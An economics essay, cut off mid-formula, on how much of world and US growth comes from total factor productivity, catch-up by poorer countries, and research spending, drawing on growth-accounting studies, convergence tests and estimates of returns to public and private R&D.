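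Studies that measure education as an input can find much less TFP growth. In *How Important are Capital and Total Factor Productivity for Economic Growth?*, Baier, Dwyer and Tamura (2006) used data on 145 countries, with more than a century of figures for 23 of them. They attributed only 14 percent of growth in output per worker to TFP and the rest to physical capital and education. Their 2002 version of the study attributed 3 percent to TFP. Because this remainder more than quadrupled between drafts, it is a poor basis for precise claims about technology.

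Easterly and Levine (2001) argued against the emphasis on accumulation, writing that how countries come to save and invest more is not the central problem in explaining growth. In *The Empirics of Growth*, Bosworth and Collins (2003) examined 84 countries from 1960 to 2000 and traced much of the disagreement among earlier studies to measurement problems and differences in data and definitions.

### Jorgenson's claim that most growth is replication

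The strongest claim that inputs drive growth concerns the United States. Using accounts for 65 industries, Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels found in *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth* (2018) that capital and labor supplied nearly 80 percent of output growth from 1947 to 2014. Productivity, their measure of innovation, supplied the rest. They had concluded in an earlier paper, *Long-term Estimates of U.S. Productivity and Growth* (2014), that most American growth replicates existing technology. On this view, a firm that opens a second plant identical to its first, with an identical workforce, doubles its output without innovating.

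Jorgenson and colleagues present this as a reversal of Solow's result. But Crafts and Woltjer describe Solow's seven-eighths as a share of growth in labor productivity, while Jorgenson's 20 percent is a share of growth in total output, which also reflects growth in the workforce. Crafts and Woltjer add that Solow's figure was unusually high.

Much of the gap closes when the figures are put on the same basis. Suppose, in round numbers, that output grows 3 percent a year and hours grow 1 percent. If productivity contributes a fifth of output growth, that is 0.6 points, or 30 percent of the 2 percent growth in output per hour. Multiplying by 1.5 to include induced investment raises the contribution to 0.9 points, or 45 percent, still well short of the 80 percent that Jones gets for American output per hour since 1948 using the capital-output convention. Part of the remaining gap arises because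 Jones's figures exclude the government sector, where official statistics record almost no productivity growth, more or less by assumption.

The replication argument works for a growing workforce. If there are 1 percent more workers, 1 percent more of the same machines will keep output per worker constant. But the argument doesn't explain rising output per worker, because a second identical loom adds much less to a weaver's output than the first did.

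The capital-output ratio can be used to estimate how quickly diminishing returns would slow growth if TFP stopped rising. Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, close to Jones's broadest measure for the United States, and that workforce growth and depreciation are the same as in the earlier example. Investment must then be 24 percent of output to keep capital per worker growing 2 percent a year. If TFP stopped growing and people kept investing 24 percent of output, output per worker would rise by only about 15 percent more before leveling off, equal to roughly seven years of growth at the old rate.

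People could try to keep capital per worker growing at 2 percent anyway. Output per worker would then grow only 0.67 percent a year, and the investment needed would rise to 47 percent of output after fifty years and 91 percent after a hundred. The return on capital, after depreciation, would fall from about 6 percent to below 1 percent within the first fifty years, so investors would stop funding this growth long before the hundred years were up.

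Jorgenson and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote in 2014 that innovation is vital for maintaining gains in living standards in the long run. When they project future growth, they forecast labor and productivity, then assume that capital grows at the same rate as output, so each point of TFP growth adds 1/(1 – α) points to output growth, exactly as in the capital-output convention. Jorgenson and the economist Khuong Vu applied the same method to the world economy. The accounts of past growth credit capital separately, but in the projections its growth follows from labor and productivity. It is therefore hard to accept Jorgenson and colleagues' conclusion that policies to stimulate innovation would have only a very limited effect, except as advice for the few years after a recession.

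"Replication" is also a poor description of what firms were buying. The price of computers fell 21 percent a year from 1960 to 2010 relative to prices in general. Price indexes for computers adjust for quality, so a machine that does twice as much counts as roughly twice as much capital. Better chips raise TFP in the industries that make computers, but count as more capital in the offices that use them. An insurance company that replaced its 1990 computers with 2010 models was adopting new technology, even though the accounts record its spending as capital input.

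The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has counted research and development as investment since 2013, and the 2018 accounts include it among the capital inputs. Some of the growth that firms paid researchers to produce is therefore in the 80 percent that Jorgenson and colleagues attribute to inputs, so organized research could have contributed more than the 20 percent they attribute to innovation.

Crafts and Woltjer point out that investment may also raise productivity, for example if firms learn by installing new equipment, and that growth accounting cannot test this. The diminishing-returns argument therefore doesn't prove that technology causes all the growth in capital that keeps pace with output. They also report that capital deepening mattered much more, relative to TFP, during East Asia's catch-up growth than during Western Europe's. Countries can grow for decades by raising the share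 of income they invest, and the resulting rise in the capital-output ratio is a separate contribution from capital under either convention.

### What else the remainder contains

If labor is measured by counting workers or hours, the effects of better schooling are counted as TFP. To separate them, economists group workers by education and weight each group's hours by its pay, on the assumption that higher pay reflects higher productivity. Fernald and colleagues did this with three skill groups and found that it raised labor's contribution to world growth in 1996–2007 by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would lower their markup-adjusted TFP growth for those years from 1.54 percent to about 0.8 percent. An adjustment of that size would remove more than half of the 1.20 points of TFP in the middle row of the table for 1950–2024.

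TFP also depends on which firms have the capital and workers. If a badly run firm keeps its bank loans while a better competitor can't borrow to expand, total output is lower than it could be with the same inputs. Li and colleagues estimated that worsening misallocation of this kind reduced TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and that TFP would otherwise have grown 50 percent faster, which implies actual growth of about 1.2 percent a year. They inferred misallocation from widening gaps between firms in revenue per unit of input. Most of the increase came from productivity growing unevenly among firms in the same sector, while capital and workers moved too slowly to the more productive ones. Technology could therefore have advanced faster than measured TFP did.

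New farmland and newly discovered oil can raise TFP too, because the basic equation has no term for natural resources. A recovery from a recession can also raise it, if firms kept idle staff and machines during the slump and then put them back to work.

Errors in the output data carry over one for one into TFP. The tenth version of the Penn World Table showed China's TFP shrinking between 2009 and 2019, which put the country 83rd out of 118, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*. Version 11.0, which switched to China's official growth figures, has it growing 2.3 percent a year, the sixth-fastest rate in the world, with largely unchanged figures for inputs. Part of the difference comes from services such as education and health care, where Harry Wu's older series assumes no growth in output per worker and the official figures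 imply growth of 5 to 6 percent a year. Comparisons of productivity levels have similar problems. *Is Egypt Really More Productive than the United States?* (Inklaar and Woltjer, 2022) examines why version 10.0 put Egypt's TFP in 2017 at 23 percent above the American level.

Even with perfect data, TFP would combine many kinds of improvement in one number. The economist Arnold Harberger said there were at least 1,001 ways to raise it. One of his favorite examples was the head of a clothing firm who increased his seamstresses' output by 20 percent by playing background music in the factory. TFP growth therefore includes real productivity gains that don't come from research.

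## Separating catch-up from growth at the frontier

In growth accounting, a firm that copies a method foreigners have used for decades raises TFP just as much as a firm that invents one. But growth from copying has different prospects, because it can last only until a country has nothing left to copy. Splitting world growth into growth at the frontier and catch-up by followers requires another formula, and the size of the catch-up term depends heavily on how that formula weights countries.

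### The formula

World output growth is the average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. Splitting each national rate into population growth and growth in output per person, then adding and subtracting the frontier's growth in output per person, gives

g(Y) = y_F + Σ wᵢ (yᵢ – y_F) + Σ wᵢ nᵢ

Here g(Y) is the growth rate of world output, wᵢ is country i's share of world output, yᵢ is its growth in output per person, nᵢ is its population growth, and y_F is growth in output per person at the frontier. The middle term is catch-up, which is negative when followers fall further behind.

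The last term weights each country's population growth by its share of world output. The earlier split of world growth weighted it by share of world population instead. Under that method, catch-up is the growth of world output per person minus frontier growth, y_F.

Suppose the frontier countries produce half of world output and have a fifth of the world's people. Their population grows 1 percent a year and their output per person 2 percent. The follower countries account for the rest, and their population grows 2 percent a year and their output per person 3 percent. Total output then grows 3 percent a year in the frontier countries and 5 percent in the followers, so world output grows 4 percent.

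| Method | Population | Frontier | Catch-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Weighting by output | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Catch-up is two and a half times as large under output weights, although nothing about the two economies has changed. The poorer group's population is growing faster, which lowers average world output per person. A head count subtracts this effect from catch-up, while output weights leave it in the population term. The effect can be large enough to make catch-up negative under a head count. If the followers' population grew 3 percent a year instead of 2, world output per person would grow only 1.9 percent, more slowly than in either group.

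Output weights are therefore better for breaking down world output, while population weights are right for describing what happened to the average person's income.

### Catch-up since 1950

In Maddison's figures, US output per person grew by 2.04 percent a year between 1950 and 2008, and world output per person grew by 2.21 percent. The United States is the frontier in the table, and the followers are divided into eight regions.

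| Method, 1950–2008 | Population | Frontier | Catch-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | 1.68 | 2.04 | 0.17 | 3.89 |
| Weighting by output | 1.32 | 2.04 | 0.53 | 3.89 |

Catch-up accounted for 4 percent of world growth by one method and 14 percent by the other. Both figures would be about a tenth of a percentage point lower if we used the US growth rate of 2.16 percent for 1950–2007, which Jones takes from official American accounts.

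These estimates also depend on which countries count as the frontier. Western Europe and Japan were far behind the United States in 1950 and grew much faster for the next quarter century. If the frontier includes them, along with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its output per person grew about 2.6 percent a year. With this wider frontier, catch-up by the remaining countries was roughly zero when weighted by output and negative when weighted by population. So over these six decades as a whole, most of the catch-up that mattered for world output took place among countries that are now rich.

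The world average grew only slightly faster than the United States even though many poor countries caught up. This is partly because population grew faster in poor countries, as in the example, and partly because these countries had little weight in world output while they were poor. China had about 22 percent of the world's people in 1950 but less than 5 percent of world output. At that weight, growing five points faster than the United States would have added less than a quarter of a point to world growth, compared with 0.85 of a point at China's weight in 2008.

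The long average also combines periods of catch-up with periods in which the world fell behind:

| Period | World output per person | US output per person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.87% | 2.42% | +0.45 |
| 1973–1989 | 1.41% | 2.02% | –0.61 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.25% | 2.15% | –0.90 |
| 2000–2019 | 2.24% | 1.22% | +1.02 |

(The US figures come from Maddison for the first two periods and from official American accounts for the others.)

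The first row includes the recovery of Europe and Japan. The middle rows cover years when Latin America and much of Africa stagnated and the Soviet economies then collapsed. Since 2000 the difference has been large and positive, but almost half of the rise from –0.90 to +1.02 came from slower growth in the United States. A country that keeps growing at 3 percent will appear to catch up faster if the frontier slows down.

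### When poor countries began to converge

The standard test for catch-up, or unconditional convergence, is to plot each country's growth rate against its initial income per person and check whether poorer countries grew faster. For decades they did not. Jones found no tendency for poor countries to grow faster or slower than rich ones among 100 countries between 1960 and 2011, and output per person shrank in 14 of them. Within the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, countries such as Japan, Portugal and Greece did close in on the leaders, at about 1.8 percent a year.

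The pattern changed in the 1990s. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) repeated the test for successive decades and found divergence at 0.5 percent a year in 1985–95 and convergence at 0.7 percent a year in 2005–15. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) dates the reversal to the mid-1990s and finds it in three datasets. Average income in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

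An earlier piece by the same economists for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, makes the point without a regression. Of the 43 countries the World Bank classified as low-income in 1990, 65 percent have since grown faster than the high-income average. The share is 82 percent for the 62 middle-income countries.

This convergence is slow. At the pace Patel and colleagues estimate for 2000–2019, a country with a quarter of another's income grows only about 0.6 of a percentage point a year faster. The average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for much of the slowness. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (Verma, 2024) excludes the region and estimates the time needed to close half the gap at 53 years. African data are poor enough to make this comparison uncertain.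 Jones cites a study by Alwyn Young that used household surveys of goods such as radios and bicycles and found African living standards growing about 3.5 percent a year, roughly as fast as in other developing regions.

These tests give every country the same weight, so Lesotho affects the result as much as China does. They measure how common catch-up is among countries, and their results can't be used in the formula for world output.

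Economists disagree about whether convergence has begun. Johnson and Papageorgiou (2020), whose review Kremer and colleagues discuss, measured growth from a fixed starting date of 1960 and found no convergence. The disagreement is partly about dates, since three decades of divergence followed by two of convergence can cancel out. It is also about whether the recent convergence will last or was temporary, perhaps made possible by high commodity prices. Kremer and colleagues still find the trend after removing resource-rich countries, which counts against the commodity explanation.

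Economists also disagree about how much of the narrowing came from slower growth in rich countries. Patel and colleagues find that average growth in rich countries fell by about half a percentage point after the mid-1990s, while it rose by a little under 1 point in low-income countries and 1.5 points in middle-income ones. *Convergence from Above*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Imam (2026), attributes close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to richer economies falling back. Imam predicts each country's income from its investment, demographics and schooling, and finds that countries with incomes above the prediction later grow slowly. The estimate depends on the accuracy of these predictions, but Japan fits the pattern. According to Jones, its income per person peaked at 85 percent of the American level in 1995, and a 2026 commentary on interest.co.nz puts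 it at 63 percent now.

Catch-up has since weakened again. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) describes "nearly a lost decade of convergence", with little progress in many developing economies outside China and India. In a June 2026 World Bank essay, *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies*, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest countries since 2019. He expects a quarter of them to end 2026 poorer than they were in 2019.

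### Emerging economies and world productivity

*World Productivity*, the study of some 40 economies whose overall TFP estimates appeared in the previous section, also breaks down productivity growth by country. Fernald and colleagues measured productivity in each industry and weighted it by the industry's size in the world economy. The next table adds up their national figures, which allow for markups, and uses two editions of the underlying database that overlap in 2005–07.

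| Period (edition) | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 (2013) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 2001–2004 (2013) | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 2005–2007 (2013) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2005–2007 (2016) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2008–2010 (2016) | –0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2011–2014 (2016) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

(Contributions to world output growth, in percentage points a year.)

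In the mid-2000s the advanced economies contributed about a third of a percentage point less to world productivity growth than before, and the emerging economies made up most of the difference. World growth therefore looked steady while its source shifted from rich countries to China and, to a smaller extent, India. After the financial crisis, growth weakened in both groups. By 2011–14 China contributed more than all the other emerging and advanced economies combined, as their total contribution was negative.

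When this offset ended depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, Fernald and colleagues date the general slowdown to after 2007 for TFP and after 2010 for output per hour worked. In the later version, they say the offset lasted until the Great Recession.

Total world TFP growth also depends on where people work. Working hours grew fastest in countries with low wages, and Fernald and colleagues estimate that this lowered world productivity growth by 0.39 percentage points a year in 1996–2007 and 0.51 in 2001–14. This happens because the calculation first values every additional hour at the world average productivity. An additional hour in an Indian workshop produces less than that, so measured productivity falls, even though the worker has raised world output and made nobody less productive. Using headcounts lowers measured catch-up in the same way.

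These estimates value output at market exchange rates, and adjusting for purchasing power removes about a third of the loss. Differences in schooling don't explain the rest, because hours also grew fastest in low-wage countries among workers with similar levels of education. Studies that Fernald and colleagues cite find that workers who move to the United States earn two to four times as much as they did at home, after allowing for who chooses to move. This suggests that much of the gap between countries comes from where people work.

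### What catch-up consists of

A follower can catch up by buying machines that embody known technology, by sending more children to school, by moving workers out of farming and by removing policies that kept good firms small. Verma separated some of these for 84 economies outside sub-Saharan Africa. He compared a country near the top of the income ranking, richer than 90 percent of the others, with one near the bottom, richer than only 10 percent. Changes in the logarithm of the ratio between their incomes can be added up:

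| Change in the log income gap | TFP | Capital-output ratio | Schooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2000 | +0.39 | –0.17 | –0.14 | +0.08 |
| 2000–2019 | –0.25 | –0.24 | –0.06 | –0.54 |
| 1980–2019 | +0.14 | –0.41 | –0.19 | –0.46 |

(Negative numbers narrow the gap. Small discrepancies come from rounding.)

Physical capital and schooling account for 54 percent of the narrowing since 2000, and TFP for 46 percent. Over the four decades, capital and schooling account for the entire narrowing, because poorer countries' losses in TFP before 2000 outweighed their later gains. This is surprising because Verma uses the capital-output convention, which attributes more to TFP. He also lets capital's share of income differ between countries. Assuming the usual one third everywhere would reduce capital's contribution, so the result depends partly on how well statisticians measure capital income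 in poor countries.

The turn from divergence to convergence has a different explanation from the long-run total. Capital and schooling narrowed the gap throughout, while TFP began to narrow it only around 2000. In the full sample, where the poorest countries are mostly African, TFP and schooling narrowed the gap after 2000 almost as much as elsewhere, but capital did not, which accounts for Africa's slower catch-up.

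#### Japan and the East Asian debate

The fastest cases of catch-up also differ from one another. Japan's output grew about 9.5 percent a year from 1952 to 1973, and *Economic Growth, 1947–73* (Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson 1980) attributes about 4 percentage points of that to total factor productivity. No large economy had sustained productivity growth that fast before.

Economists expected to find something similar in the next group of fast growers, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. Young (1995), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, found much less. South Korea's output outside farming grew 10.3 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, but capital grew 13.7 percent and labor, adjusted for education, 6.4 percent. TFP contributed the remaining 1.7 points. In Singapore, TFP contributed only 0.2 points of the 8.7 percent annual growth. The share of Singapore's people with jobs had risen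 from 27 to 51 percent, and investment had risen from 11 to about 40 percent of output. Neither could rise that much again. The economist Paul Krugman used Young's results to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown quickly by adding labor and capital but then stalled.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked the results with prices. Because all output goes to someone as income, TFP growth should also equal the growth of wages and of the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income:

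g(A) = α g(r) + (1 – α) g(w)

Here r is the return on a unit of capital and w is the wage. If Singapore had accumulated capital as fast as its national accounts showed, without better technology, the return on capital should have fallen sharply. Hsieh found that it stayed roughly constant. His method raised estimated TFP growth by more than 2 percentage points a year for Singapore and about 1 for Taiwan, but his estimates for South Korea and Hong Kong were similar to Young's.

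So the low figure for South Korea holds up, but its meaning depends on the convention for crediting capital. Output per unit of labor grew 3.9 percent a year. Under Solow's convention, TFP supplied 1.7 points of this, or 44 percent. The capital-output convention, with capital's share at 0.32, raises productivity's contribution to 2.5 points, or 64 percent. Jones puts the comparable American figure at only 0.8 percent for 1973–1990, a period of slow growth. South Korea was catching up in productivity as well as in capital, and the comparison with the Soviet Union fits it badly. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack also objected, in *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory* (1999), that firms had to learn how to run unfamiliar factories and that the investment would have earned very little without this learning.

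#### China

China's growth owed more to productivity, at least in the official data. Zhu (2012) found in *Understanding China's Growth* that output per person grew 8.1 percent a year between 1978 and 2007. Under the capital-output convention, productivity accounted for 6.3 of those points, schooling for 1.2 and a rise in the share of people working for 0.6. The capital-output ratio contributed almost nothing, despite China's enormous investment, because output grew as fast as capital.

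Those numbers may be too high. In *Gold into Base Metals* (2003), Young argued that Chinese firms had understated inflation, and that correcting for this lowers annual growth outside farming in 1978–98 by 2.5 percentage points. With that correction, TFP outside farming grew 1.4 percent a year, which is respectable but not extraordinary.

Young left out farming, where some of the largest gains began. The share of Chinese workers in farming fell from 69 percent in 1978 to 26 percent in 2007, according to Zhu. Such a shift can raise output even if neither sector improves. Suppose that 70 percent of workers farm, and that each worker elsewhere produces four times as much as a farmer. If 1.5 percent of the workforce leaves farming each year, output initially rises 2.4 percent a year. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the new factory workers also need machines.

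Better institutions are harder to quantify. Kremer and colleagues tracked measures of schooling, policy and governance in many countries and found that 17 of the 20 they could compare over time had converged since 1985, most of them toward values typical of rich countries. This is consistent with reform causing the catch-up, but rising incomes can also improve institutions. The measures have also become worse at predicting growth. In 1985, a markedly better score for political rights predicted an additional 0.6 percentage points of annual growth over the next decade, but by 2005 it predicted almost none.

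### Who gets the credit for catch-up

South Korean steelmakers and Chinese phone factories used technology that foreigners had developed at great expense, so one could call catch-up a delayed return on foreign research. One could also say that the research was available to everyone, and that the countries that caught up did so because they saved, built schools and changed their policies.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, traced 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. If the frontier improves by 2 percent a year and a follower is always 45 years behind, the follower's income will be about 41 percent of the frontier's, and it will grow at the same rate without catching up. But if the lag shrank from 45 years to 25 over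 half a century, the follower would grow 0.8 percentage points a year faster than the frontier during that time.

Most developing countries are well below 41 percent, so late arrival can't be the whole explanation. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2018) distinguishes the date a technology arrives in a country from how widely people then use it. Over two centuries, arrival dates in poor and rich countries have converged, while the extent of use has diverged. A country may have had its first tractor a century ago and still do most of its plowing by hand. The tractor came from foreign research, but whether farmers can afford one depends on conditions in their own country.

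Estimates of the share of productivity growth that comes from foreign research are nonetheless high. In *Trade in Ideas* (1996), Eaton and Kortum used data on where inventors seek patents to trace ideas between 19 rich countries. They estimated that every country except the United States got more than half of its productivity growth from ideas that originated abroad. Their later study of the five leading research countries, *International Technology Diffusion* (1999), found foreign research about two thirds as potent as domestic research. Wolfgang Keller's 2004 survey, also titled *International Technology Diffusion*, puts the foreign share at 90 percent or more for most countries.

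These percentages show where the ideas came from. Eaton and Kortum's model assumes that research drives all long-run productivity growth, so the percentages can't be used to measure how much growth came from ideas. They also leave the question about catch-up open. In the 1996 model, every country eventually grows at the same rate, and its position relative to the others depends on how well it absorbs technology. In such a model, foreign research explains why Italy keeps pace with the United States. To gain ground permanently, Italy has to become better at absorbing ideas.

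The formula for world growth attributes growth in a similar way. If a follower only keeps pace with the frontier, its growth counts as frontier growth and adds nothing to the catch-up term. The dispute about catch-up therefore concerns only about half a percentage point of the 3.89 percent annual growth in world output between 1950 and 2008, though considerably more after 2000.

History offers evidence that both foreign technology and policy matter for catch-up growth. The record for fast growth has kept rising as the stock of foreign technology has grown. Britain took 58 years to double its output per person from 1780, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 years from the 1880s and South Korea 11 years from 1966, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 1991*. Good policy alone could hardly have made South Korea grow five times as fast as industrializing Britain. But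 the world stock of knowledge doesn't explain the gap between North and South Korea, since both had the same stock to draw on. China also faced the same stock before and after its 1978 reforms, and Zhu estimates that its TFP fell by about 1 percent a year in the quarter century before them.

Technology and reform multiply each other's effects, so no division of the credit is uniquely correct. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if one of them had been different. Without any foreign research, there would have been almost nothing to catch up to. But if research had stopped in 1950, many countries could still have caught up for decades using what the leaders already knew. Even in 2008, the average person outside the United States produced about $6,500 in Maddison's 1990 dollars, less than the roughly $9,600 the average American had produced in 1950. This growth would not have included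 mobile phones or modern rice varieties, and it would probably have been slower.

A change in the pace of research today would likewise affect the frontier first and most followers only much later. An estimate of research's contribution over a few decades should therefore include only part of catch-up. A rough approach is to count only the part that comes from productivity, which Verma puts at 46 percent since 2000. Applying that share to the table's 0.53 points for 1950–2008 gives about a quarter of a point a year. That figure leaves out new technology that followers bought as machines, but it includes gains from moving workers out of farming, which need no new research. It also includes the results of followers' own research, which is no longer small. South Korea now spends about 5 percent of its output on research and development, one of the highest shares in the world.

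## Estimating research's contribution from research spending

Governments have surveyed research spending for more than half a century, so economists can use it to estimate research's contribution to growth. They add up past spending into a stock of research, estimate how much extra output each dollar of that stock produces, and multiply by the growth of the stock. This method attributes roughly a fifth of the growth in US output per hour to research. The result depends heavily on the return on research and the speed at which old research loses its value, both of which are hard to measure.

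### How the method works

The stock grows as new results come into use and shrinks as old ones become obsolete:

Rₜ = (1 – δ) Rₜ₋₁ + Eₜ₋ₖ

R is the research stock, δ is the share of it that becomes obsolete each year, E is inflation-adjusted spending, and k is the number of years before research affects production. Research's contribution to a year's output growth is then

ρ × ΔR / Y

where ΔR is the increase in the stock, Y is the previous year's output, and ρ is the rate of return, the extra output per year from each dollar in the stock.

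The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)* lists the stock of privately financed research in the United States as $2,677 billion in 2018 and $2,748 billion in 2019, in 2012 prices. At the 30 percent return the Bureau assumes, the additional $71 billion raised annual output by about $21 billion. Output in the private nonfarm sector was about $14 trillion, so the research contributed 0.15 percentage points to the sector's growth.

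The 30 percent is an assumption that the Bureau took from studies of firms, industries and individual research projects, and doubling it would double the estimated contribution.

Other economists calculate the contribution by multiplying the research stock's percentage growth by an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the stock rises by 1 percent. The two methods agree in any one year if the elasticity equals ρR/Y, but their results diverge over time. Research stocks have usually grown faster than output, so a constant elasticity implies that the return on each dollar keeps falling. The Bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives this as the reason for holding the rate of return constant instead.

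### The one-fifth estimate

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett combine the American figures in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They start from the Bureau's figures for 1988–2022, when output per hour grew about 1.9 percent a year and TFP about 0.8 percent. Privately financed research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the TFP growth.

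For public research they rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which they read as attributing a quarter of TFP growth to it. This adds 0.2 percentage points and brings the total to 0.4, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

The private figure covers only spillovers, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid for the research. The Bureau leaves out the direct returns because its measures of labor and capital already include the researchers and their equipment, whose cost should roughly equal the technology's value to the firm that develops it. Since the national accounts began treating research as investment, the direct returns have appeared under capital deepening. The Bureau's current page, *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, tells users to count both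 spillovers and direct returns for the total effect.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts research's direct contribution at 0.1 percentage points a year for 1987–2024. The underlying index, which FRED publishes, gives 0.13. Output per hour grew an average of 2.0 percent a year over the same period, and spillovers again contributed 0.2 points.

Since Erdil and Barnett used their estimate, Fieldhouse and Mertens have lowered the share of postwar TFP growth they attribute to public research from one quarter to one fifth, in the December 2025 version of their paper. But they put the contribution at 0.19 points a year for both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021, so Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.2 still holds.

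The Bureau's own estimate for public research is much lower. Its *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* gives 0.05 points a year for 1987–2016, based on an assumed return of 10 percent. The Bureau chose a low return because much public research has no commercial purpose, and because it was reluctant to rely on essentially the only relevant study, which covered 16 countries and found public research about as productive as private. The contribution would have been 0.15 points at the 30 percent return the Bureau assumes for private research.

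| Points of annual US growth | Erdil and Barnett | Adding direct returns | Using the Bureau's figure for public research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private research, spillovers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research, direct returns | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Public research | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Research's share | 21% | 26% | 19% |

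A fifth to a quarter is therefore a fair reading of these sources, before counting the extra investment that higher productivity induces.

Erdil and Barnett check their numbers against spending, but the check is weaker than it looks. By their numbers, capital deepening supplied about half of the growth in output per hour and private research about a tenth. American investment in capital, at $5 trillion a year, is also five times private research spending, and they take the matching ratios as support. But firms decide how much to spend on research based on the returns they keep, and the tenth attributed to private research consists entirely of benefits that go to other firms.

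### How Fieldhouse and Mertens measured public research

Congress might spend more on research when the economy is doing well, or when a promising technology is already on the way, so comparing government research budgets with later productivity growth would not show whether the spending caused the growth. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, economists at Texas A&M University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, therefore looked for funding changes made for other reasons.

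They collected the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation for 1947–2019. They found 257 large changes, meaning increases of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. For each one, they read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had acted. They left out 46 that they judged to be responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research funding in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others were motivated by a long-term mission, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

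They then tracked what happened for up to 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research, the stock market and military spending. An increase in nondefense funding large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1 percent had no clear effect on TFP for several years. TFP then rose gradually and was about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Valuable patents and new science and engineering doctorates increased before most of the productivity gain, as one would expect if research was the cause.

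Part of that 0.2 percent came from additional schools, universities and roads that states and cities built after the funding increases. After subtracting an allowance for this infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an elasticity of 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15. Across that interval, the 0.19 points would range from about 0.16 to 0.26.

The real uncertainty is larger than this range. Much of the estimate's precision comes from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race produced some of the largest funding changes. Without those years, the result is only marginally significant. Leaving out all NASA funding gives the same elasticity of 0.11 but a wider interval, up to 0.20. If the effect of defense research is also estimated separately, the interval without NASA funding includes zero. Doubling the assumed rate of obsolescence lowers the elasticity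 to 0.09, and setting that rate to zero raises the elasticity to 0.18.

For defense research, the estimates range from –0.13 to 0.20, and none is statistically significant. The growth calculation sets the effect of defense research to zero. Zero is a cautious choice and may be too low, since military funding supported early computers and the internet. Secrecy slows the spread of military technology, so its benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

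The first version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, from May 2023, estimated returns on nondefense research of 150 to 300 percent a year. The latest version estimates 140 to 210 percent. These high returns apply to a small amount of capital, averaging only 3.9 percent of GDP. A companion paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, estimates that fully funding the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law, would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. Over seven years, that adds at most 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

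### What would happen if research stopped

The method behind the one-fifth estimate credits research only with increases in the stock. Spending that replaces obsolete research is therefore counted as contributing nothing to growth, although output would fall without it. So the estimate doesn't imply that four fifths of growth would continue without research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's numbers show how much this can matter. Nondefense research makes up about half of the government's research capital, which official statistics depreciate at about 16 percent a year. If all nondefense research stopped, total government research capital would shrink by about 8 percent in the first year. With an elasticity of 0.11, TFP would fall by 0.9 percent. Since the research had been contributing 0.19 points to annual TFP growth, stopping it would lower growth that year by more than a full percentage point.

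That prediction is hard to believe because it extrapolates far beyond any funding change in the data, and engineers would not forget a sixth of what they know each year. The 16 percent is the rate at which research loses value as an asset, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses slower rates for spillovers because knowledge takes time to spread. But even if the stock lost only 4 percent a year and the elasticity stayed the same, stopping the research would reduce TFP by 0.2 percent in the first year on top of the lost growth. The total effect would be about twice the growth-accounting estimate of research's contribution.

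Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, build their whole estimate on the idea of stopping research. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Jones who wrote *The Facts of Economic Growth*.) They imagine a country that does no research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research spending, but every later advance arrives a year late, so its output is lower by one year's growth forever. The ratio of benefits to costs is

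(g / r) / (x / y)

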